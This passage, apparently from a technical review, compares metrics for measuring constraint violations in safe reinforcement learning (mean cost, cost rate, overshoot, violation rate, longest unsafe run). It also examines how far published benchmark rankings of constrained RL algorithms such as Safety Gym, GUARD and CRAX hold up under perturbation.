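| Policy A | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 |
| Policy B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100 |

Five common ways of summarising these costs give different answers:

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Safer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 24 | 24 | Equal |
| Mean cost divided by budget | 0.96 | 0.96 | Equal |
| Floors over budget | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | B |
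| Mean overshoot | 0.8 | 15 | A |
| Highest cost | 28 | 100 | A |

Each measure suits a different kind of harm. If every unsafe step does the same damage and the robot will meet the five floors equally often, the policies are equally harmful. If the owner pays a fixed fine for each floor where the robot exceeds the limit, B is cheaper. If the robot can survive a few extra unsafe steps but not 75 of them, A is better.

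The number of floors over budget also depends heavily on the budget chosen. With a budget of 30, A would be within budget on every floor, and with a budget of 19 it would be over on all five. B is over on one floor in both cases. This sensitivity is common in constrained reinforcement learning because Lagrangian methods tend to bring the cost close to the limit.

### Mean cost and cost rate

The mean episode cost of the finished policy is the total cost of the test episodes divided by their number. With C_i for the cost of episode i and N episodes:

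mean cost = (C_1 + C_2 + … + C_N) / N

The mean episode cost estimates J_c, the quantity that an expected-cost budget limits, so a tester needs it to check the constraint as written. It doesn't show how costs vary between episodes, and it can be far from J_c when the test has few episodes. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, averaged final costs over 100 episodes in a task of their own but over only 10 in tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. The earlier example policy costs 250 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the rest, so a ten-episode test would contain no bad episode about 35% of the time and would measure a cost of 0.

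The final mean also leaves out everything that happened during training. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the cost rate as well:

ρ_c = total cost during training / total steps during training

They admit this choice is "nonobvious and potentially controversial", but give several reasons for it. A lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened. A rate is easier to interpret than a total and allows some comparison between training runs of different lengths. It also has a simple relation to the budget. If T is the average episode length, the average training episode was within budget when ρ_c × T ≤ d. With 1,000-step episodes and a budget of 25, the rate must be at most 0.025.

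Very different training runs can meet that condition. Over 1,000 episodes, one run might cost 24.5 in every episode, another might alternate between 0 and 49, and a third might cost 200 in each of the first 100 episodes and 5 in each of the other 900. All three have a cost rate of 0.0245. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the problem with oscillation and say that the steady run is clearly preferable.

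They also warn that a much longer run can have a low average rate despite many unsafe steps early on. If the third run continued for another 9,000 episodes at a cost of 5 per episode, its rate would fall to about 0.007, while the number of unsafe steps would rise from 24,500 to 69,500. A lower rate therefore means fewer unsafe steps only when the runs are equally long.

Finally, they argue that equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk, so a measure should count all costs, not only those above the budget. This is hard to reconcile with their saturation-point argument for having a threshold at all. If the saturation-point argument holds for a given cost, a run that averages 5 against a budget of 25 is no safer in practice than one that averages 20, yet its cost rate is a quarter as high. Cost rate makes more sense for broken vases, each of which is a loss, than for noise that bothers nobody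 below a certain level.

Final cost and cost rate can also rank algorithms differently. Across Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier ended training with an average excess over the budget that was 1.8% of plain PPO's, compared with 2.6% for PPO with a multiplier. But TRPO's cost rate was slightly higher, at 26.5% of plain PPO's compared with 24.5%. The differences are small, but someone training in a simulator would look at the final excess, while someone training on a real robot would look at the cost rate.

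### Cost divided by budget

Dividing the mean cost by the budget puts results for different budgets on one scale:

normalised cost = mean cost / d

A value above 1 means the policy is over budget on average. Brahmanage and Kumar use this measure to compare their method, BCRL, with four others that can follow different budgets. The following results are for a task in which Safety Gym's Point robot presses buttons. Reward is also normalised.

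| Method | Reward | Cost | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.53 ± 0.01 | 1.68 ± 0.13 | Unsafe |
| CAPS | 0.04 ± 0.15 | 0.58 ± 1.42 | Safe |
| CCAC | 0.68 ± 0.14 | 4.31 ± 3.20 | Unsafe |
| LSPC | 0.09 ± 0.20 | 0.69 ± 1.03 | Safe |
| BCRL | 0.07 ± 0.18 | 0.79 ± 2.10 | Safe |

BCRL counts as safe because its mean cost of 0.79 is below 1. However, the number after the ± is more than twice the mean. The caption doesn't say what that number measures, but if it is a standard deviation, some results must have been far over budget, because costs are never negative. Each entry combines three training runs, three budgets and 20 test episodes, which makes 180 episodes if every run was tested at every budget.

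The reported figure can't be the standard deviation of three averages, one per training run or one per budget, because even the most uneven case, two averages of 0 and one of 2.37, has a standard deviation of only 1.37. If it describes nine averages, one for each combination of run and budget, at least one of them must be more than five times its budget. If it describes the 180 individual episodes, one in eight might have had a cost of 6.4 times its budget and the rest a cost of zero. Other patterns would also fit, but all of them include at least one episode with a cost of more than six times its budget.

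The classification is still correct, because the constraint limits expected cost. BCRL receives the same classification on all 38 tasks in the comparison. This means that its average cost was within budget on each task, but it could still have exceeded the budget often.

Reward matters as well as cost. On this task, the three methods within budget earned rewards between 0.04 and 0.09, while the two over budget earned 0.53 and 0.68.

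Averaging normalised costs over several budgets can also hide the fact that a policy's cost doesn't change with its budget. Suppose a policy always costs 15, whether the user sets a budget of 10, 20 or 40. Its normalised costs are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which average 0.875, so it appears safe even though it exceeds the budget of 10. Very small budgets can instead inflate the average, since a cost of 5 against a budget of 1 gives a ratio of 5, which can dominate the other ratios. For a budget of 0, the ratio is undefined.

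Ray and colleagues divide by something else. They take the excess over the budget and divide it by the excess of plain PPO in the same environment:

normalised violation = max(0, J_c − d) / max(10⁻⁶, J_c of PPO − d)

Dividing a policy's excess over the budget by PPO's excess shows how much of an ordinary algorithm's violation remains, but the score depends on how far PPO exceeds the budget. With a budget of 25, a policy with a cost of 30 scores 0.05 if PPO's cost is 125 and 5 if PPO's cost is 26. In CRAX, PPO sometimes ends under budget even though it doesn't optimize for it. The denominator would then shrink to one millionth, and an excess of 5 would give a score of five million.

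### Overshoot and penalised return

Overshoot is the amount by which the mean cost exceeds the budget:

overshoot = max(0, J_c − d)

Mankowitz and colleagues calculate the overshoot in each altered environment and then average the results. This order prevents a low cost in one environment from cancelling a violation in another. If the tester averaged the costs from the five floors first, A and B would each have a mean cost of 24 and an overshoot of 0.

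Within each environment, though, cheap episodes can still offset expensive ones. The policy with a cost of 250 in one episode out of ten has no overshoot at a budget of 25. Kwon and colleagues, in their work on algorithm distillation, instead calculate the excess for each episode before averaging:

mean excess = average of max(0, C_i − d)

For the same policy, the mean excess is 0.1 × 225 = 22.5. The mean excess is never smaller than the overshoot, and the two are equal only if no episode under budget offsets one over it. A paper that reports "average violation" should specify which of the two was measured.

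Both measures count unspent budget as zero, so they can't distinguish a policy with a cost of 24 from one with a cost of 2. The unspent budget may matter for a robot that is about to face altered physics.

Measured overshoot also tends to be too high when the test has few episodes. Suppose a policy's true mean cost is exactly the budget of 25, and the measured mean is normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 10. Measurements below 25 count as zero overshoot and those above count in full, so the average measured overshoot is about 4, although the true overshoot is 0. Running more episodes in each test environment reduces this bias, but adding environments does not, because each one has its own upward error.

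Mankowitz and colleagues combine overshoot with return in a single score:

penalised return = return − 1,000 × overshoot

Here overshoot is measured in cost per step, and the maximum reward is 1 per step. If an unsafe step has a cost of 1, each unsafe step beyond the budget therefore cancels the reward of one perfect step. With D4PG, the penalty lowers the score from 673 to 491 for ordinary training and from 734 to 635 for worst-case training on both return and cost, so the gap between them grows from 61 to 144.

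The score allows one curve to be drawn instead of two, but the ranking can depend on the weight of 1,000. Training on the worst case for return alone gave a higher return than training on the worst case for cost alone, but a lower score after the penalty, 542 against 579. With any weight below about 391, it would have the higher score. The tasks don't determine the right weight, just as they don't determine the right fixed penalty in training. An owner who would never trade a collision for one more step of good walking needs to see the two parts of the score separately, and Mankowitz and colleagues publish both.

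The weight also depends on the unit of cost. Policy B's mean overshoot is 15 unsafe steps per episode, or 0.015 per step, so the policy loses 15 points of return. If the same weight were applied to the cost per episode, B would lose 15,000 points.

### How often and by how much

The share of episodes over budget, which Kwon and colleagues call the violation rate, separates frequent violations from rare ones. It treats a cost of 26 the same as a cost of 500. They therefore report it together with the mean excess, and the two are related by:

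mean excess = share of episodes over budget × average excess in those episodes

The same relation holds for the five floors. Policy A is over budget on 40% of them by an average of 2, which gives 0.8. Policy B is over on 20% of them by 75, which gives 15.

Earlier studies of in-context policies judged safety by mean cost. Kwon and colleagues added the two other measures, which gave conflicting results in both running tasks, Ant and HalfCheetah. The third column for CDT comes from dividing the last column by the second.

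| Task and method | Episodes over budget | Average excess when over | Mean excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, Safe AD | 35.6% | 6 | 2.2 |
| Ant, A-Lag | 18.4% | 12 | 2.2 |
| Ant, CDT | 36.4% | 111 | 40.5 |
| HalfCheetah, Safe AD | 12.3% | 20 | 2.5 |
| HalfCheetah, A-Lag | 15.8% | 13 | 2.0 |

In Ant, A-Lag went over budget about half as often as Safe AD but by twice as much each time, so their mean excess was the same. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag went over more often than Safe AD but by less. CDT and Safe AD had almost the same violation rate in Ant, but CDT's mean excess was 18 times as large, a difference in safety that the violation rate alone would not show.

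The measures can also lead to opposite conclusions about whether a safety mechanism works. In Ant, turning on A-Lag's multiplier reduced the share of episodes over budget from 21.0% to 18.4%, but it raised the mean excess from 1.56 to 2.23 because the average violation grew from about 7 to about 12.

These figures average over every episode that a policy spends in a new task, so they don't show how its behaviour changes between episodes, as a curve by episode number would. A-Lag's violation rate and mean excess dropped after the first episode in all five environments. In Ant, Safe AD's violation rate dropped at the second episode and then rose again. An average over ten episodes would overstate the risk of a policy that violates mainly at the start and then runs for months, and understate the risk of one that is getting worse.

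A policy can also do well on both measures by failing at its task. In the dark grid world, CDT exceeded its budget in 10.8% of episodes, the lowest share of the three methods, but it almost never found the goal. Brahmanage and Kumar's ship-navigation test gives a similar result. CCAC came too close to other vessels at a rate of 11%, compared with 26% for BCRL and 30% for the human captains whose voyages the researchers replayed. But CCAC never reached its destination in the test voyages, while BCRL did in 88% of them.

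### Time in violation and the longest run

When each unsafe step costs 1, the share of time in violation is

(C_1 + C_2 + … + C_N) / (T_1 + T_2 + … + T_N)

where T_i is the number of steps in episode i. The calculation is the same as for cost rate, but it uses test episodes of the finished policy instead of the training record. The results for the four-legged lunar robot took this form, with a separate percentage for each limit. It is easy to convert into seconds and to compare across episodes of different lengths. It does not show severity. Against a speed limit of 0.25 m/s, walking at 0.26 counts the same as running at 1.

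It also does not show how the unsafe steps are distributed over time. If a robot acts every 0.05 seconds, 25 unsafe steps could be 25 separate contacts of 0.05 seconds each or one contact lasting 1.25 seconds. A motor may tolerate the brief overloads but overheat during the long one.

Eckel and colleagues developed a measure that distinguishes long constraint violations from short ones. Their motivating case is a simulated agent that has to get as close as it can to the centre of a forbidden circle without entering it. Two of its paths have similar total costs, but the agent spends eight consecutive steps inside the circle on the first path and never more than three on the second. Their direct safety reason for preferring the second path is that long violations are likely to do more harm than short ones. They also prefer it because brief contacts with the boundary help the algorithm learn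 more precisely where the boundary is.

Their measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), takes four steps to calculate:

1. In each training episode, find the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps and divide it by the episode's length.
2. Take the highest of these values in each batch of episodes.
3. Divide training into thirds, and in each third keep only the worst share of batches. The published results use the worst tenth.
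4. Average the values that remain.

On the hardest version of the circle task, CPO and WCSAC, which limits the CVaR of cost, both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, however, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC. In a 50-step episode, those values correspond to 10 and 25 unsafe steps in a row.

But WCSAC's final policy was safer. Its cost was 0.01 against a limit of 5, while CPO's was 8.28. EMCC describes how an algorithm explores during training, so a good value doesn't mean that the final policy meets its budget.

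A policy can even get a low EMCC by ignoring the constraint. On the same task, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier learned to cross the forbidden area by the shortest route. Its EMCC in the last third was 0.19, the lowest of the five algorithms, but its final cost was 9, almost twice the limit. The two figures are consistent, because nine consecutive steps are 18% of a 50-step episode. Eckel and colleagues point out that this behaviour is visible in the mean cost, which stays above the limit.

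Step 2 makes the measure depend on batch size. In the circle tasks, CPO and TRPO collected ten episodes per batch and the other three algorithms collected one. Suppose one episode in ten, at random, has a longest run of 0.5 and the others have none. The average over all batches is then 0.05 with one episode per batch and about 0.33 with ten, although the behaviour is identical. CPO's value was lower than WCSAC's even though its larger batches raise the measure, so that comparison still holds. When testing finished policies, a tester can avoid the problem by recording the longest run in each episode and using the same number of episodes for every policy.

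### Episodes that end early

An episode may end before its time limit because the robot falls, crashes or leaves the permitted area. Total cost is the average cost per step multiplied by the number of steps, so a robot that fails quickly has less time to accumulate cost.

Suppose one robot walks for 1,000 steps, 30 of them unsafe, and another falls over after 100 steps, 20 of them unsafe. With a budget of 25 unsafe steps, the first robot is over budget and the second is within it, even though the second fell and was unsafe in 20% of its steps, compared with 3% for the first.

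Perturbation makes total episode cost more likely to mislead, because altered conditions cause more failures that end episodes early. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated drone under disturbances of increasing strength. From the weakest disturbance to the strongest, cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. These early terminations lowered total episode cost at the stronger levels, so a reader who saw only that total could conclude that the drone became safer as the disturbance grew.

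The same distortion can occur without any deliberate disturbance. Eckel and colleagues trained the one-legged Hopper under a speed limit, in a task where episodes can end early. In the first third of training, TRPO with a multiplier had a lower mean episode cost than SAC-LB, which replaces the multiplier with a smooth barrier. But TRPO's episodes were much shorter, and its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.76 for SAC-LB. Eckel and colleagues conclude that SAC-LB explored more safely at this stage.

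That conclusion is less certain than it looks, because the measure divides each run of unsafe steps by the length of the episode. Eight consecutive unsafe steps out of ten therefore score four times as high as 200 out of 1,000, although the second violation lasts 25 times as long. The order had also reversed by the last third of training, when TRPO's value was 0.24 and SAC-LB's was 0.90. Testers who care about duration should report the longest run both in seconds and as a share of the episode.

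Cost per step can be averaged over episodes in two ways. If one episode has 10 unsafe steps in 1,000 and another has 10 in 20, pooling all the steps gives 20/1,020, or about 2%, while averaging the two episodes' percentages gives 25.5%. The pooled figure is the share of operating time that was unsafe, whereas the second figure gives each episode equal weight regardless of its length.

Neither figure shows why an episode ended. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a car that drives safely for 99 steps and crashes on the next has a cost of at most 1, or 1% per step. One possible correction is to count every step lost to the failure as unsafe, which would give the robot that fell after 100 steps a cost of 20 + 900 = 920. This correction would unfairly penalise a robot that stopped early because it had finished its task, so the tester first has to separate failures from successes.

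### What to report after a perturbation test

- **The budget, the rule for summing costs and the length of an episode.** Without all three, readers can't tell how many unsafe steps the budget allows.
- **Mean cost and return in every test setting, including the nominal one.** An average over settings makes policies A and B look the same, and cost without return rewards a policy that does nothing.
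- **The share of episodes over budget and the average excess in those episodes.** Either number can improve while the other gets worse.
- **The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, with the number of episodes tested.** A mean below the limit can include episodes at six times the budget, and a small test may miss them.
- **The share of episodes that ended early, the reasons, and the cost per step.** Failures can lower the total cost.
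- **The longest unsafe run in seconds, if harm grows with duration.** The total cost is the same for one long violation and many brief ones.
- **The cost rate and length of training, if any training took place on real equipment.** Those unsafe steps really happened, however safe the finished policy is.
- **The meaning of every ±.** Variation between episodes describes the risk in a single run, while variation between training runs describes how reliably the algorithm produces a safe policy.

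## How far benchmark rankings can be trusted

People choosing a training algorithm usually start from a published comparison, but these comparisons disagree about which constrained method is best. The rankings depend on the measures just described, the tasks, the number of training runs and the settings of each algorithm, and small changes in these choices can change the order.

### From Safety Gym to GUARD

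In 2019, Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments. The algorithms were PPO and TRPO, which ignore the cost, a version of each with a Lagrange multiplier, and CPO. They trained each algorithm three times per environment, using 10 million steps per run for the Point and Car robots and 100 million for Doggo. The table gives average results at the end of training, relative to plain PPO.

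| Algorithm | Return | Excess over budget | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

Ray and colleagues ranked every policy that broke the budget below every policy that met it. CPO therefore ranked below both Lagrangian methods, although its return was more than twice theirs. This ranking contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO's updates and inferred that Safety Gym was harder than the tasks used in earlier tests of CPO. They had also left out the original method's learned predictor of failures.

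CPO's excess was far larger than that of the Lagrangian methods on all three robots, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The order of the two Lagrangian methods is less clear. Ray and colleagues say that, among methods that roughly meet the budget, one beats another if it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other. Over all 18 environments, TRPO with a multiplier has the higher return but also the higher cost rate, so neither method beats the other. On the six environments they recommend to researchers with limited computing power, TRPO with a multiplier beats the other Lagrangian method, with a return of 0.565 against 0.38 and a cost rate of 0.322 against 0.323.

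*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to 16 algorithms and 54 environments, adding new robots, camera input and multi-agent tasks. *On-Policy Algorithms*, the results page of the OmniSafe software library, covers 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost budget of 25. CPO's mean cost is within budget on all six speed-limit tasks and over it on all eight navigation tasks. The 2019 conclusion about CPO therefore holds for navigation, which Safety Gym tested, but not for speed limits.

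*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared seven safe methods on 72 combinations of robot, task and hazard. All seven built on TRPO and used the same network size, the same learning rate and a target cost of zero. Lagrangian methods generally had the lowest costs. CPO and a variant of it kept most of TRPO's return but were less safe, especially on complex robots. Two other methods correct each action before the robot carries it out. *GUARD* rates them better than the Lagrangian methods at reducing cost in one passage, but the least safe group in another. They did well on simple robots and badly on complex ones, which may explain the contradiction.

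GUARD's scores also need careful interpretation when hazards change. Zhao and colleagues replaced stationary hazards with ones that chase the robot and trained the methods on both. For most methods, the ratio of their cost to TRPO's was lower with the chasing hazards, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that safe algorithms are resilient to harder constraints. But TRPO's own cost rose. If TRPO's cost rose from 50 to 200 and a safe method's rose from 20 to 40, the ratio would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 even though the safe method's cost had doubled.

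### CRAX and its two orders

Tomilin and colleagues (2026) trained seven safe reinforcement learning methods and plain PPO for CRAX on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each method had ten runs per task and level, and each run lasted 500 million steps. A method counted as safe if its mean cost was below 25, and the safe method with the highest reward won. The last two columns of the table are based on the published costs and rewards and the same rules, but with the safety threshold raised to 27.

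| Method | How it handles cost | Safe | Wins | Safe, limit of 27 | Wins, limit of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | Lagrange multiplier | 96% | 2 | 100% | 1 |
| FOCOPS | Limits the size of policy updates | 83% | 6 | 96% | 6 |
| PPOPID | Multiplier with damping terms | 79% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows while over budget | 71% | 8 | 88% | 7 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 | 88% | 5 |
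| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 50% | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| Sauté PPO | Unspent budget as an input | 25% | 1 | 25% | 1 |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 12% | 2 | 12% | 2 |

PPOLag was the safest method but had only two wins, while P3O had the most wins and was over budget in 7 of the 24 cases. PPOLag often gave up more reward than the budget required. On Point Goal at Level 2, it finished with a cost of 7.3 and a reward of 16.7, while FOCOPS finished with a cost of 24.6, just within budget, and a reward of 73.3. Someone who cannot tolerate an over-budget policy would prefer PPOLag, and someone who can retrain until a run complies might prefer P3O or FOCOPS.

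The ranking also depends on the task. All six of FOCOPS's wins came from navigation and the two-link arm. On Walker Pathway at Level 1 it scored 877, compared with P3O's 9,137, so its good overall record is no reason to use it on a walking robot.

An algorithm can also win with a poor result or by a tiny margin. P3O won Level 3 of Spider Lift with a reward of 0.1, from a robot that had barely learned to walk. On Point Goal at Level 1, FOCOPS earned a higher reward than PPOLag (37.2 against 34.3), but PPOLag won because its cost of 24.9 was within the limit and FOCOPS's 25.1 was not. Many results are this close to the limit. PPOPID exceeded it five times, never by more than 1.5. Raising the limit by 2 changes the winner in four of the 24 cases and increases the share of cases in which CRPO counts as safe from 58% to 88%. A strict limit makes sense for a machine that must comply, but a gap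 of 0.2 in mean cost is poor evidence that one algorithm is safer than another.

Counting violations during training would change the rankings again. Tomilin and colleagues measured them at Level 1 for PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS. P3O had the most on every task except Point Circle, and on Humanoid Velocity its average overshoot was larger than the budget itself. It also learned fastest on average, a trade-off that suits training in a simulator much better than training on a real robot. PPOPID violated the budget less than PPOLag on every task where either violated it, as its designers intended.

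### Same methods, different benchmark

Five of CRAX's safe methods also appear in OmniSafe's results, where the budget is again 25.

| Method | Safe in CRAX | Mean cost below 25 in OmniSafe |
|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 96% | 8 of 14 tasks |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 of 14 |
| PPOPID | 79% | 8 of 14 |
| P3O | 71% | 4 of 14 |
| Sauté PPO | 25% | 12 of 14 |

Sauté PPO ranks last of the five in CRAX and first in OmniSafe. The tasks differ, and CRAX trained for 50 times as many steps, but one setting may explain much of the reversal. When Tomilin and colleagues set the discount factor in Sauté PPO's budget update to 0.95, the method ignored the constraint on all three tasks they tried, with costs between 84 and 102. At 0.999, it met the budget on all three, but its reward was slightly negative on two. In OmniSafe, Sauté PPO's reward is negative on all four button-pressing tasks, so its good safety record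 there comes partly from policies that do little of the task.

Results can also differ between implementations of the same algorithm. OmniSafe compares its own version of plain PPO with those in two other libraries. On the one-legged Hopper, the three versions earned rewards of 2,680, 1,835 and 839. But when Tomilin and colleagues matched an Ant speed-limit task to its Safety-Gymnasium original, separate implementations of PPOLag both reached a reward near 3,000 with costs close to 25.

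### How many training runs are enough

Two runs of the same algorithm on the same task can end very differently because each uses a different seed, which determines its random numbers. To measure this variation, Tomilin and colleagues trained all eight methods with 20 seeds on every Level 1 task. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for the mean result and expressed half its width as a percentage of that mean.

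The interval's half-width averaged about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. For example, if three runs have a mean reward of 50, a half-width of 40% gives an interval from 30 to 70, so another method with a mean of 60 might not be better. The interval shrinks faster than the usual square-root rule predicts, as that rule alone would reduce 90% at two seeds to 57% at five. This is probably because two runs give a poor estimate of how much runs vary, and standard intervals are wider to allow for this.

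A narrow interval can be misleading when it comes from only a few seeds. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree, so a researcher who stopped at three would not have known that later runs varied more.

CRAX's main results use ten seeds, which gives a half-width of about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but around 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. Some of P3O's wins are therefore doubtful. At Level 1 it beat PPOLag by 7% on Spider Lift and Sauté PPO by 0.5% on Walker Pathway, margins much smaller than the half-widths on those tasks.

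Safety Gym's three seeds per environment would be too few to rank methods on any one task. Its overall averages are more reliable because each combines 54 runs. They can separate an excess of 59% from one of 2 or 3%, but they provide little evidence of a real difference between 2.6% and 1.8%.

### A tuning change that reverses the order

Clipping, the PPO setting that tripled PPOLag's reward on Point Push, also changes how the methods rank. CRAX's main comparison used a clipping value of 0.3, taken from default settings that other researchers had tuned for robots without safety constraints. Tomilin and colleagues also varied this and other shared settings one at a time. The table gives reward followed by cost on Point Push at Level 1, after 300 million steps and with three seeds. The last column instead raises the entropy coefficient, which sets the bonus for varied actions, from 0.005 to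 0.02.

| Method | Default settings | Clipping value of 0.1 | More varied actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 25.3 / 24.6 | 81.2 / 24.9 | 70.1 / 25.0 |
| PPOPID | 31.4 / 25.2 | 81.4 / 25.1 | 69.7 / 24.9 |
| P3O | 34.0 / 25.3 | 82.1 / 25.9 | 74.5 / 25.7 |
| FOCOPS | 50.3 / 24.2 | Not used | 29.3 / 24.8 |

With the default settings, FOCOPS gets the highest reward and PPOLag gets about half as much. With a lower clipping value, all three PPO-based methods get far more reward than FOCOPS and are within about 1% of each other. On this task, a setting unrelated to safety mattered much more than the choice between a multiplier, a damped multiplier and a growing penalty. Under the strict limit of 25, PPOLag would rank first, because the other two are slightly over.

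FOCOPS doesn't use clipping, so this change could not help it. Tuning one of its settings raised its reward to 71.2 in a longer run, which closed about two-thirds of the gap. FOCOPS's win on this task in the main comparison may therefore be due in good part to the default settings.

GUARD gives every method the same network and learning rate, which isolates the way each handles cost. But a shared setting can suit one method and hurt another, as the extra variety in actions did in the last column. Giving each method the same number of tuning runs would be fairer, though it would take more compute. Ray and colleagues tuned their algorithms by hand and warned that the results did not show each one's best performance.

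Cost was much less sensitive than reward. On Point Goal and Point Push, PPOLag, PPOPID and FOCOPS kept cost within about 1.5 of the budget in all but one configuration. The finding that they can hold cost near a chosen level is therefore more reliable than their ranking by reward.

### Camera images and different starting points

Most CRAX policies receive exact readings from the simulator. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO, PPOLag, P3O and FOCOPS on small colour images from either an onboard or an external camera. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, not even PPO, which has no constraint to satisfy. On the other three, every method earned less reward with the onboard camera than with exact readings, and less still with the external camera. The cost budget was also harder to meet with images. A ranking based on exact readings may therefore be a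 poor guide to how methods will perform on a robot that depends on a camera.

Another experiment changed how training began. In one version, a method trained on Levels 1, 2 and 3 in turn, with a third of the steps on each. In the other, which Tomilin and colleagues call safety transfer, plain PPO trained on Level 3 for half the steps, then a safe method continued training from the resulting policy.

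Neither approach helped on Point Goal. On Reacher Reach, working up through the levels improved every method except PPOPID, but after safety transfer only FOCOPS met the budget. Both approaches helped on Walker Pathway, where policies trained directly on Level 3 had been too cautious and left much of their budget unused. On Humanoid Height, only working up through the levels helped. Learning the task before the constraint, much as a loose starting budget allows, can correct overcaution on one task but leave habits on another that the safe method fails to remove.

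In the safety transfer experiment, the safe method trains and finishes on Level 3. Despite its name, the experiment doesn't test perturbation, so it can't show what happens when the environment changes after training.

### Does the order survive perturbation?

These rankings mostly come from tests at one budget in an unaltered environment. CRAX varied the budget only for PPOLag, so it doesn't show whether P3O would still have the most wins at a budget of 5. Tomilin and colleagues also note that they judged safety only by expected cost. A method that ranks well on average cost could rank badly on the worst tenth of episodes.

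In recent work, Chen and colleagues test several algorithms under altered conditions and plot safety against performance separately for each altered factor, with one point per algorithm. The plots make it easy to see when the ranking changes, but the algorithms were trained unequally, which could also change the ranking.

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms to manage simulated diabetes, then tested the policies on patients not included in training. Policies that satisfied their constraints in training often violated safety requirements on the new patients. Adding a filter that blocked unsafe actions increased the time that patients' blood glucose stayed in the target range by 13–14% for PPOLag and CPO. The violations are good evidence that compliance in training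 does not guarantee compliance later. They do not establish whether the algorithms' ranking changes, because all eight could get worse and stay in the same order.

*CORE-RL* (2026) tests PPO, TRPO and their Lagrangian versions on a simulated car, with mass and friction at 75%, 100% and 125% of nominal. It runs 10,000 episodes for each policy in each setting and allows failures in at most 5% of them, with a cost budget of 100. Plain PPO broke the safety limit in 19.9% of episodes with nominal physics, 21.6% with 25% more friction, and 18.2% with a heavier car and less friction. Changes of about two percentage points could reverse the ranking of two methods with similar failure rates, but probably not of two with very different rates. But PPO ignores cost, and a Lagrangian policy trained to run close to its limit might be more sensitive to changes in physics. Even if the ranking held throughout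 this test, the evidence would cover only one kind of robot and modest changes in physics.

In 2023 experiments by Queeney and colleagues, the switching algorithm, which works much like CRPO, met the budget in the nominal environment more often than the Lagrangian algorithm but did worse in altered environments. These results are not directly comparable, because the nominal ones describe behaviour during training and the others describe finished policies. They still suggest that the method that does better in the nominal environment may not be the safer choice elsewhere.

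No 2025 or 2026 result described here establishes whether the methods' ranking holds in altered settings. Testing this directly would take little compute once the policies are trained. CRAX's main comparison produced 1,920 policies, from eight methods, 24 combinations of task and level, and ten seeds. Running each policy for 128 episodes in nine altered settings would take about 2.7 billion steps, or 0.3% of the steps used to train them.
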